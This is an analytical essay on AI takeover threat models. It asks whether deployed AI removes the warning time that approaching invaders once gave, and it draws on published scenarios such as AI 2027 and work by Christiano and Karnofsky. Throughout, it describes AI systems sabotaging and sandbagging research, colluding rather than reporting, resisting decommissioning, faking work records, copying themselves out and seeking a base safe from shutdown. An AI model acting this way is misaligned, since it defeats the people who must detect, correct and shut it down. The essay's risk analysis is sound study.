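# AI already deployed inside society, and the missing approach phase of conquest

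## What the approach gave defenders, and the claim that AI starts inside

Writers on AI risk use "AI takeover" to mean an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. They worry mostly about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals or behaviour depart from what their developers and users intended. Nobody has seen a takeover, so people often reason from conquests in human history about how one might happen and whether anyone could stop it.

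Most of those conquests had an approach phase, when an army or fleet was travelling to its target and people could see it coming. An AI takeover might lack this phase, because AI systems that companies, ministries and armies have already installed do not have to travel anywhere. Some writers therefore argue that prior deployment (people placing AI systems in the economy, networks and institutions before any of those systems acts against people) would take away time that defenders used to have.

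### Kokotajlo's three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) compared AI takeover with three early sixteenth-century campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses and conquered an empire of several million people within about two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize for Portugal the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, and he had largely done so by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

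Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly despite four handicaps. The conquerors he described held a minuscule fraction of the world's resources. Their technology and their diplomatic and strategic cunning were better than their opponents', but not that much better. They knew very little about the places they were invading. They were also disunited, and Cortés had to interrupt his campaign to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

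In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo argued that conquest is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you" rather than one big trial of strength, and that each victory brings allies for the next fight. He was answering the view that an AI would start as an outsider, appearing in a lab somewhere with very little money, and so would need some god-like advantage to outmatch the rest of the world combined. He also sketched a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the advised side wins and the advisers turn out to be the real rulers.

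He concluded only that these cases suggest takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think. He said that he was not a historian and that one set of cases "doesn't prove anything about AI". When readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he later withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. That dispute is about how small forces win, and the post does not discuss how much notice the defenders had.

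Cortés reached the island of San Juan de Ulúa, off the Mexican coast, on 20 April 1519, according to the Newberry Library's *Europeans Invade the Aztec Empire*. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, 202 days later, on 8 November, according to Fitch (2004), in *The Conquest of Mexico Timeline*. The emperor Moctezuma used the time to gather information. The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, relates that he had kept a watch on the sea since the first Spanish ship in 1517, that he sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and that he then ran "a veritable war room", with some messengers arriving as others left. But he had no good option. His sages searched their libraries for any account of the strangers and found next to nothing. He offered tribute, and apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed. By the time they neared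 the city he knew that they won battles in the open field, and that a costly fight at his own gates would set his subject peoples against him, so he let them in. Fitch's timeline has Cortés arresting Moctezuma within a week, but Townsend argues, partly from sworn testimony in later court cases, that the Spaniards probably stayed as guests for about five months before arresting him in April 1520.

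### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument about AI runs like this:

1. The approach phase gave defenders warning of a conquest.
2. People will deploy capable AI widely, because it is useful.
3. An AI that people have already deployed needs no approach.
4. So if deployed AI turns against people, they will have less time to respond than they would against an attacker who had to travel.

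Moctezuma's case supports the historical claim that the approach gave defenders warning. He had more than six months' warning and still lost, but this is consistent with the argument, which requires only that defenders are worse off with less warning. The argument doesn't specify how much warning would be enough.

The forecast that AI will be widely deployed rests on commercial pressure. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines organisations that switch off their AI advisers once these become frighteningly capable and opaque, and then fall behind their competitors. Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have all published scenarios in which AI is at work throughout society before it turns against humans. The pace of adoption is uncertain. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as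 the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

A long gap would matter because a newly trained system that nobody had yet put to work would still be in the lab, as Kokotajlo's opponents imagined. It would have something like an approach phase, since it would first have to get out and find money and machines. The argument is therefore weakest for a system that turns against people soon after training, and much stronger for one that does so after years of service. But AI could be running parts of a power grid or an army's logistics long before it was doing half of all knowledge work.

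The claim that deployed AI needs no approach is also about adoption, and how true it is depends on what the system is authorised to do. A chatbot that answers customers' questions is inside a company only in a limited sense, because it would still have to cross the company's network to reach the payments system, and defenders can watch for that. An agent that already runs the payments system would not need to take that step.

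All three premises could be true even if AI were perfectly loyal. Misalignment appears only in the "if" of the conclusion, and the premises give no reason to think it more likely. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay that uses the same analogy, lists alignment failure among the assumptions that "might not end up holding". Someone who thinks alignment failure is very unlikely can therefore accept every premise without being much alarmed.

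### Response window and reaction time

"Less time to respond" needs a definition. The response window is the moment at which the harm becomes irreversible minus the moment at which defenders notice the threat. Reaction time is how long the defenders need to identify the attacker, decide what to do and do it. Defence is possible only if

response window > reaction time.

Security engineers have long worked with the same inequality, which the security writer Winn Schwartau puts as P > D + R. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) traces the idea to his 1999 work and defines P as the time an attacker needs to succeed, D as the time the defender needs to detect the attack, and R as the time the defender needs to restore a safe state. The response window is P − D, the time left once the defender has detected the attack. Guards at nuclear sites work under the same constraint.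 According to slides on physical security by Sandia National Laboratories (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, once an intruder is detected, the guards must reach the target in less time than the intruder still needs. The slides also include the rule "no assessment = no detection", which means that a tripped sensor does not count as detection until a person has looked at the alarm and judged it. An entry in an AI system's logs that nobody reads would not count as detection either.

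The end of the window is harder to place than the start. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the risk, and that it might come years before anything dramatic happens. If he is right, defenders who count down to a visible seizure of power will overestimate how much time they have.

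The window can also be negative. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security breaches and found only five hacking or malware cases with an exact record of how long the thieves took to extract data. Four of these also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the thieves had extracted the data before the victim noticed anything. Four cases are very few, and the researchers call the pattern a first approximation.

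Early notice is not always enough either, as their opening example shows. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked his own plane and told ground control that he had done so. This was a case of insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access uses it to do harm. He had no approach to make because he was already in the cockpit. Detection was immediate, but the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning, and the Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8 on weekdays.

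The table below compares a conqueror with a deployed AI. **All the numbers are invented** and only show how the quantities interact. Scouts sight the conqueror 200 days before he reaches the city, which falls the day he arrives. The AI needs three days to do irreversible harm, and its operators notice after one.

| Invented figures, in days | Conqueror seen 200 days out | Deployed AI | Deployed AI, rehearsed shutdown |
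|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders notice | day 0 | day 1 | day 1 |
| Harm becomes irreversible | day 200 | day 3 | day 3 |
| **Response window** | **200** | **2** | **2** |
| Time to identify | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time to decide | 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Time to act | 60 | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Reaction time** | **100** | **4** | **1.25** |
| Time to spare | 100 | −2 | 0.75 |

The operators in the middle column react 25 times as fast as the city does, but they are still two days late. Even if they noticed the attack in its first minute, they would have three days to respond and need four. They could respond in time if they had already prepared and practised a shutdown.

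This example depends heavily on the attack taking only three days. If the AI needed a year to do irreversible harm and its operators noticed on the first day, they would have almost a year to stop it. Prior deployment removes the approach before the attack but doesn't make the attack itself faster, so anyone who makes the argument has to defend the assumed speed separately.

### What prior deployment changes

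Splitting the attacker's time P into travel (T) and the attack proper (A) turns the condition for defence into

T + A − D > R.

Prior deployment can act on three of these quantities. It removes T, at least as far as the system's permissions reach.

Starting inside may lengthen D. A Spanish ship off the coast of Mexico was so strange that anybody who saw it knew something had happened. A deployed AI sends instructions all day with valid credentials, as its owners intended, and a harmful instruction may look much like the rest. Ordinary intruders already go unnoticed for a long time. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents for which Farhang and Grossklags had exact figures, discovery took 198 days on average. An AI that belongs on the network would presumably have less to hide than those intruders did.

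It may also lengthen R, because removing an AI system disrupts the work that depends on it. If the system handles a bank's payments, switching it off stops the payments, so managers will want to be sure the alarm is real first. Even after they decide to switch it off, they still need a replacement. Meanwhile, rivals who leave their own systems running gain an advantage, which is the competitive pressure that *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes.

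But deployment could also help defenders, because a system's behaviour could give them the warning that distance once did. People who have run a system for years have had time to test it, log what it does and learn how it normally behaves. That could shorten both D and the time to identify the attacker. An AI's operators would have plenty of records to consult, while Moctezuma's sages had none about the Spaniards. Suppose the operators in the invented example had noticed something odd ten days before the attack began. Their window would be 13 days, and their slow four-day reaction would be quick enough.

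How much operators gain from watching a deployed AI depends on whether it does anything odd before it turns on them. If it behaves well until then, they will find very little. The AI would also learn a lot about the institutions it worked in, much as Cortés, during his months as a guest, consulted mapmakers and sent men to look over the surrounding towns.

People would also own the machines that a deployed AI runs on and control its electricity and permissions. An invading army brings much of its strength with it, but a deployed AI would depend on its hosts, as the Spaniards did in Tenochtitlan. They relied on the city for every meal, and Townsend cites a resident's recollection that when people stopped feeding them, their horses began to eat the straw mats off the floors. Hosts can cut off supplies much faster than they can raise an army. In the summer of 1520 the city drove the Spaniards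 out, with heavy losses. The Spaniards came back and won, largely because ships that the Aztecs could not reach kept bringing them men, horses and powder.

For an AI, the equivalent of those ships would be copies of itself on other people's machines, a problem that the research organisation RAND has explored in an exercise. While the system runs only on its owners' machines, they can shut it off, which gives them an advantage over defenders facing an approaching fleet. But they have to be willing to do so, and that also depends on what they would lose by removing it. A hospital that cannot treat patients without its AI may take a long time to decide to cut the power, even if doing so takes only a minute.

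## Published scenarios in which AI is deployed first and turns later

Several writers have described, in arguments and forecasts, how people might come to depend on AI systems that later turn against them. The writers disagree about how much an AI would control by the time it turned and how much warning people would get, so their accounts imply very different amounts of time to respond.

### Useful systems that fail together

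The best-known account is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that developers train a model by searching through an enormous number of policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeping the ones that score well. A policy that aims to gain influence would also score well, because doing the assigned job well is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore can't tell from the scores whether a system is seeking influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few match what the developers intended. He is somewhat reassured that training proceeds by small changes, which might settle a system on roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

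In Christiano's scenario, ordinary customers install AI systems because they are useful. The systems sell services and give sensible-looking policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being decommissioned. People roughly understand what is happening, but they can't tell how large the overall risk is, and the remedies are expensive. Christiano adds that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

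In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail at once. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave as intended, because they stand to gain more from the aftermath of such a failure than from the existing order. He expects this failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance pushes others into conditions they never met in training, and frightened people make matters worse. In a quiet version, military leaders find that an order has no effect, then discover that their emergency response runs through the same systems.

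Defenders in this story may have years to respond, counting from the first small failures, but they can't tell what those failures will lead to. If they start counting at the break, the response window is zero or negative, because the harm is already irreversible when they notice it.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to a workshop of researchers, Christiano (2023) described what AI would be running before a takeover. AI systems design and operate factories, warehouses and data centres. They write the large majority of code, handle complicated litigation, make most trades and run most investment firms, and they would do the fighting in a war. People still work in these fields, but they need AI to tell them what is happening.

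AI systems also do most of the monitoring, because people can't keep up with decisions made at that speed. The time it takes to detect an attack (D in the earlier inequality) then depends on whether the monitors report honestly. Christiano doesn't think this reliance on AI is bad in itself. In his hopeful futures, good AI also keeps bad AI in check. AI systems eventually could take over if they acted together, but people don't let it get to that point until they have good grounds to believe that the systems would not try.

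Christiano also explains in the talk how people could waste a warning. Suppose an AI system wrecks the server it runs on, and its developers train it not to do that again. It may learn to behave, or only to avoid bad behaviour that people are likely to catch, and Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. Developers who keep correcting the failures they can see might end up teaching their systems that half measures don't work. When a listener asked about AI taking over a single country first, he said he would be surprised by such an obvious warning. He expected smaller and stranger incidents that people would need some imagination to connect with a catastrophe. He put the chance of outcomes like these at "tens of percent".

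### Why people might keep the systems running

*Takeover Not Required*, part of a series in which individual writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own views, is mostly about why people would leave AI systems in place after watching them steal money. It argues that no AI will need to seize power grids or financial systems because people will hand them over. Businesses adopt whichever model does best on the widest range of tasks, so a model powerful enough to threaten everyone would probably already be running large parts of the economy.

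The essay illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that use equally good AI to guide their trading. One employs a team to work out why the AI recommends each trade before anyone acts on it. The other follows the recommendations without trying to understand them, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more.

This example assumes that the AI already outperforms human traders reliably, so checking can only cost money. If the AI had a serious flaw, the careless firm might lose everything and the careful one would outlast it. But market discipline works only on flaws that cause losses. A misaligned AI that traded well until it turned would make the careless firm rich, and competition would spread the AI further.

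The essay compares shutting down AI in an emergency to cutting off electricity. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. An AI shutdown would be much harder, because leaders would have to convince people of a disputed threat and get rival governments to join in.

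The Edison story is fairly weak evidence about emergencies, since people get nothing in return for what they give up for a tribute. In early 2020, governments closed schools and businesses for weeks, at far greater expense, because they expected many people to die otherwise. By then, though, the disease was visibly killing people. With AI, officials might have to act on odd test results that experts were still arguing about.

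A stronger example in the MIRI essay is a hospital that saves 100 patients a week, then adopts AI and starts saving 200. Anyone who later proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more people die each week, even though everyone accepted those deaths shortly before. The loss from removing it grows with each more capable model. The essay concludes that "we can just shut it down" is a "fabricated option", meaning that people could physically do it but nobody should expect them to. That goes too far as a general rule, since a hospital could keep a way of working without the AI.

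### AI 2027, stage by stage

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, gives dates for this sequence. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. The table lists the stages of the "race" ending, in which the leaders continue despite a serious warning because a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

| Date in the story | What the AI is doing | What people know or decide |
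|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does OpenBrain's research and runs its cybersecurity | Researchers find signs of sabotage and circulate a memo |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 carries on with the same work | The *New York Times* publishes the leaked warning; a committee of company and government members votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which serves its aims | The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy |
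| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises leading politicians and military commanders | The public ignores a few critics; this is probably the last month in which people could keep control |
| 2028 | Agent-5 reaches the public and the military, and manages factories that turn out a million robots a month by the end of the year | Officials almost always accept its recommendations |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1 | Most people believe that the AIs are aligned |
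| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Nobody can stop it |

People in this story get good warning. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research with random noise added to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. But the probes also give false alarms, and each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. Company leaders can see exactly what they would lose by pausing, while the evidence of danger is circumstantial.

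The researchers notice the problem in September and people lose control around the end of December, so the response window is about three months. The committee votes within about a month, and officials had already agreed in August to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The committee has enough time but makes the wrong decision. Clearer evidence might have changed two votes, while a fourth month would probably not have changed any. Measuring the window up to the killings would make it seem almost three years long, which is the mistake Kokotajlo warned about.

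The order of events is also unusual, because Agent-4 is already working against its developers inside one company before the public has ever used it. Wide deployment comes later, partly because Agent-4's successor argues for it. The spread through the economy takes more than two years and happens in full view, so it is a kind of approach phase, but people experience it as an economic boom.

The AI also needs those years to become self-sufficient. In December 2027 Agent-5 might manage an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. An AI that still depends on people has to leave them alive and in control of at least some of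 the systems it runs on.

### A base safe from shutdown

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each were only about as capable as a skilled human, because there would be so many of them. He sets aside the question of why they might turn on people.

His estimate compares the computing needed to train such a system with the computing needed to run it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers used for training could then supply

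10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The inputs are rough, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without making the number of copies small.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the developer installs the first copies to do research and make money. Other companies and governments then put AI into high-level decision-making and perhaps into cars, robots and military drones. Most of the systems behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People catch a few of them stealing or lying, but nobody stops using AI as a result. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could stop a takeover early. He compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see that others will join them.

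Even if AIs were already deployed throughout society, people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers once the AIs' intentions became obvious. So Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them, or make a deal with a government.

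Moving to a separate site brings back a stage that defenders could notice, because somebody has to buy land, pay for electricity and take delivery of machines. Deployment has shortened the attacker's travel time (T in the earlier notation) without reducing it to zero. Karnofsky answers that the property would officially belong to humans, and that people might see AIs gathering resources there without grasping the scale of the threat. The AIs might also hide on a company's own servers instead and fake the records of their work. Defenders would then have to rely on checks that the AIs don't control, such as an independent measurement of what the machines are computing.

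Karnofsky doesn't think slow deployment would make people safe, and he considers it in many ways more dangerous than filling the world with AI. If people allowed human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers, the rest would be available to any AI that escaped, a situation the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few helpers and earn money to rent more machines, with little competition from other AIs.

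That seems right about the danger, but it doesn't show that deployment leaves the response window unchanged. The lone AI would have to grow from a few stolen servers to a population large enough to fight. It would leave traces at every stage, although from outside they might look like an ordinary trading firm renting computers. People would have more time to notice it, and they would still have an economy that worked without it. An AI already spread through the economy could do harm sooner, and switching it off would be more disruptive. Shulman's image is an argument for guarding spare computers, which people could do at any level of deployment.

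### Why one defector is a local problem

In every one of these accounts except Shulman's scenario of a single escaped AI, many AI systems have to turn at about the same time, or at least decline to stop the ones that do. Christiano writes that one badly behaved system would generally not be a problem in a world full of AI, because other systems would oppose it or report it to people, who could then correct it.

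As a made-up example, suppose ten AI systems each have a 10% chance of turning on their owners.

- **If the systems are independent**, the chance that all ten turn is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The chance that at least one turns is about 65%.
- **If all ten are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw**, so that either all turn or none does, the chance that all ten turn is 10%. The other 90% of the time nothing happens.

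The average number of defectors is one whether the systems are independent or identical copies. If they are independent, people will probably see a defection while about nine honest systems remain to help deal with it. Identical copies would all defect together, which makes the disaster bigger and removes the small failures that would have served as a warning.

Shared training is the obvious source of correlation, but Christiano describes another, which is the systems' expectations of each other. Each system has no reason to rebel while it expects the others to stay loyal, because they would crush it, but nothing deters it from joining if it expects them to rebel. He compares this to a human revolt or coup. The systems could shift from loyalty to rebellion if a war made it harder for people to notice and respond to problems, or if a few systems rebelled and the rest saw them get away with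 it.

How easily a rebellion spreads depends on how many systems a takeover would need. Imagine 100 systems, five of which have rebelled. A sixth has good reason to stay loyal if success takes 60, but it wins by joining if success takes only six. People can therefore make loyalty more stable by keeping the required number high, for example by limiting permissions so that no small group of systems controls anything vital.

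Companies train their models separately and customers adapt them further, so the systems in use won't all be alike, which makes correlation less likely. Skill at coordinating may also improve gradually, giving people a chance to see AIs cooperate in small ways before they can do so on a large scale. But companies might use similar training methods and produce similar flaws, and systems with different goals can still make a deal. In AI 2027, the Chinese AI sees what Agent-5 is doing and bargains for a share instead of telling anyone.

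AI 2027 also has one dominant American company, which makes correlation easier. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two strong competitors trail the leader by only a month, because the real race looked more like that at the start of 2026. More rivals would mean more independent observers of each system, but would also make it harder for any one company to pause.

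Agent-3 is weaker than Agent-4 and not especially honest, but it isn't colluding with Agent-4, and it produces the best evidence anyone gets about Agent-4. When Agent-5 arrives, only Agent-4 is still capable of monitoring it, and Agent-4 is on its side. So using AI to check AI can greatly speed up detection, provided the checker doesn't share the flaw or the interests of the system it checks.

### Trading instead of fighting

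A different objection is that AI systems embedded in an economy would have no good reason to rebel. In his *Quick takes*, Matthew Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with goals of their own to integrate into society and campaign for legal rights, then use those rights to get jobs and acquire property. Trading would let them get rich without destroying resources or risking defeat in a fight.

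*AI Rights for Human Safety* considers a proposal to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. It argues that this would promote peace in the way economic interdependence does between countries, because both sides would gain far more from trade than from war. *The case for AI property rights* extends the argument to a time when human labour is worthless and people live off their investments. It argues that even then, AIs that confiscated human property would weaken the system of ownership that protected their own.

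If this is right, prior deployment makes an attack less likely, because an AI that has been working and saving for years has much more to lose than one that has just left the lab. On this view, not every increase in AI's role in the economy is a step towards human defeat.

One reply is that the losses from a war might be trivial to an AI that stood to gain control of everything afterwards. Property rights also depend on enforcement, and if AIs took that over, people would be relying on the AIs' restraint. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether sufficiently capable AIs with property rights wouldn't soon own all the property. *The case for AI property rights* itself concedes that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had.

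The most serious problem with the trading argument is timing. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a misaligned AI may expect to lose its advantage soon, and it can't save for a future it won't see. It also has no secure property rights to protect today. A patient AI with secure rights might well prefer to trade, which is a reason to change the AI's incentives, but offers little reassurance while they remain as they are. The argument also doesn't address accidental harm or an AI that misjudges its chances.

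Barnett's claim about single systems does not solve the problem of correlated failure. Karnofsky accepts that many companies and governments will have AI, but replies that this balance of power won't help if the AIs coordinate against people. The two disagree mainly about whether AIs would see themselves as on the same side.

### How much of this had happened by late 2026

Some of the assumptions about deployment have held up well. According to the MIRI essay, early safety researchers argued about how strictly labs would isolate a powerful model. Labs instead let their models write and run code with little supervision, and businesses connect those models to their tools and databases. The US military already uses commercial AI models.

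AI 2027 has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. They also found that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. This autumn, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

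That estimate changed their forecasts sharply. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive before 2029. In the November update, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

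Most of Christiano's 2023 list has not come true. People still manage factories, investment firms and courts, even if many now ask an AI for advice. If the new forecasts are right, AI could become capable enough to take over before it runs most of those things.

Christiano wrote in 2019 that broad deployment becomes less likely the faster progress goes, and that with very fast progress the same problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. His current view looks much more like the second case. He gave the interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, as a private citizen shortly after joining OpenAI's board. In it, he puts the chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, absent any slowdown. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be more than people could control. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines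 are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a large group of AI agents working inside a company takes control of that company, copies itself out, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

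In this version, the prior deployment that matters is inside the developer. The agents start with access to the company's research and computers but have to break into everything else. That approach phase might be short, and only the company's own staff would be well placed to see it begin. The public is poorly placed to help them watch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a widening gap between the most advanced models, which labs keep to themselves, and those everybody else can use.

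The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On his timetable, people would have more than a decade to install AI throughout the economy first, as in Christiano's original story, and as long to learn how the systems behave and practise working without them.

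## Soldiers hidden in a cargo: Troy and Breda

In the scenarios above, people bring AI into their institutions themselves because they want the work it does. Attackers have long exploited that kind of willingness by hiding soldiers in something the defenders wanted. The best-known example, the Trojan horse, is a legend, but a Dutch captain did much the same thing at Breda in 1590, and enough records survive to follow it almost hour by hour.

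### The wooden horse

In book 2 of Virgil's *Aeneid* (in Theodore Williams's 1910 translation), the Greeks have besieged Troy for ten years and failed to take it. They build a giant wooden horse, hide soldiers in it and sail away, but only as far as a nearby island. A Greek named Sinon lets the Trojans capture him and claims he escaped from his own side, who meant to sacrifice him. He says the Greeks built the horse to make amends for stealing a sacred image of the goddess Pallas, and made it too big for the gates because the Trojans would one day carry the war to Greece if they got it into their citadel. His story gives the Trojans a reason to want the horse inside and explains why it doesn't fit through the gates.

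The priest Laocoön has already objected. He warns that the horse may hold soldiers or be a siege engine, and he throws a spear at its side, which sounds hollow. Then two serpents come out of the sea and kill him and his sons. The Trojans decide that the goddess has punished him for damaging her offering, so they dismiss his warning. They break open their wall and haul the horse in. It sticks four times, and each time weapons clash inside it, but they keep pulling. The prophetess Cassandra, whom nobody ever believes, foretells what will happen. That night Sinon lets the soldiers out, and they kill the sentries and open the gates to the returning army.

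The Oxford classicist Armand D'Angour says in Pickles's *Did the Trojan Horse exist?* that Troy did burn down but that the horse is "an imaginative fable". The story therefore illustrates the trick but isn't evidence that it would work on real guards.

### Breda, hour by hour

Breda is a town in Brabant, in the south of the Netherlands. In 1590 the Dutch were in revolt against Spain, which had held the town and its castle since 1581. A skipper named Adriaan van Bergen regularly delivered peat, the usual fuel there, to the castle by barge. According to the nineteenth-century historian John Lothrop Motley, in *History of the United Netherlands*, van Bergen told the Dutch commander, Maurice of Nassau, that he went in and out so often that the guards hardly bothered to search him. Maurice chose a captain, Charles de Héraugières, to lead the soldiers who would hide in the barge.

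The fullest early account is a French pamphlet of 1591, which Hallema (1925) reprinted in *De oudste gedrukte bronnen der Bredasche turfschiphistorie*. Its anonymous writer claimed to follow the leaders' own report and made a hero of Héraugières, so it is hardly neutral, but it gives the days and hours of events. The table is based on it.

| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 25 February, 10 p.m. | The soldiers set out on foot to meet the barge and fail to find it. The skipper later blames a companion who had overslept. |
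| Monday 26 February, evening | They board. Contrary winds hold them up until Thursday. |
| Thursday 1 March, before dawn | Freezing and out of food, they retreat to a Dutch fort to recover. |
| Thursday, 11 p.m. | The skipper reports better weather and they return to the barge. |
| Friday 2 March, 9 a.m. | The barge reaches the outskirts of the castle and waits for 25 hours. |
| Saturday 3 March, from 10 a.m. | It passes the last barrier, which the guards close behind it. A corporal inspects it. It runs aground and takes in water. |
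| Saturday, 2 to 3 p.m. | The guards open the sluice, and Italian soldiers from the garrison pull the barge into the castle. |
| Saturday, midnight | The attack begins. |
| Sunday 4 March, about two hours after the guardhouses fall | The vanguard of Maurice's army arrives, and Maurice soon follows with the rest. The town comes to terms within an hour of opening talks. |

The attacking force numbered about 70 men, though estimates differ slightly. The contingents in the 1591 pamphlet add up to 68, Hallema counted 73 names on the surviving rolls, and a letter written that month about the men's reward mentions 75. *Leermomenten in oorlogstijd* (Vos, 2017), a Leiden master's thesis on the town's defences, also gives 75.

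Vos puts the garrison at 350, of whom only about 50 were in the castle that night, most of them asleep. Many of the others had gone into town to enjoy the last days before Lent. Fifty is probably a little low, since the pamphlet describes 36 men making one sortie and 16 more in a single guardhouse. Just before the fighting, a captured soldier told Héraugières that he faced 350 men. To keep his own men's spirits up, Héraugières told them there were 50, which seems to have been nearly right for the castle alone.

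Vos and Bailey (2011), in *The Turfship. Breda. 1590*, both put Maurice's army at about 4,600. About 40 of the garrison died. The attackers lost one man, who fell into the water in the dark and drowned.

### Why the garrison let them in

After a long winter, the castle was short of fuel. Its receiver, the official in charge of supplies, pressed so hard for the peat that Héraugières brought the operation forward by a day. When the barge ran aground, soldiers from the garrison hauled it in with ropes. The 1591 pamphlet compares them to the "miserable" Trojans.

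The corporal who inspected the barge came out in a small boat, went into the cabin and opened a hatch. Only a plank separated him from the hidden men, and luckily for them, nobody coughed. According to the pamphlet, he did his duty and found no sign of anything but peat. The historian Jan Wagenaar, in *Vaderlandsche historie. Deel 8* (1753), thought he had been careless. The Duke of Parma, Spain's governor in the Netherlands, also thought so, and had him beheaded in Brussels along with several officers. The winners had some reason to make the check sound thorough, because that made their luck look like God's doing. But a more careful man might have seen nothing from the hatch either. He would have had to dig into the cargo, and the garrison was about to unload it anyway.

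The garrison had more chances to discover the soldiers that afternoon. Its men took off so much peat that daylight began to reach the soldiers below, before the skipper got the men to go for a drink. Later he kept the pump going to cover the soldiers' noise. The guards sent someone to ask about the racket and accepted the answer that the boat was old and leaked, which was true.

According to Motley, the governor had also heard rumours that the Dutch were planning something. He guessed that their target was Geertruidenberg, another town under his command, and went there, leaving an inexperienced young relative in charge of Breda. Maurice had encouraged this mistake by spreading false reports of where the army was going.

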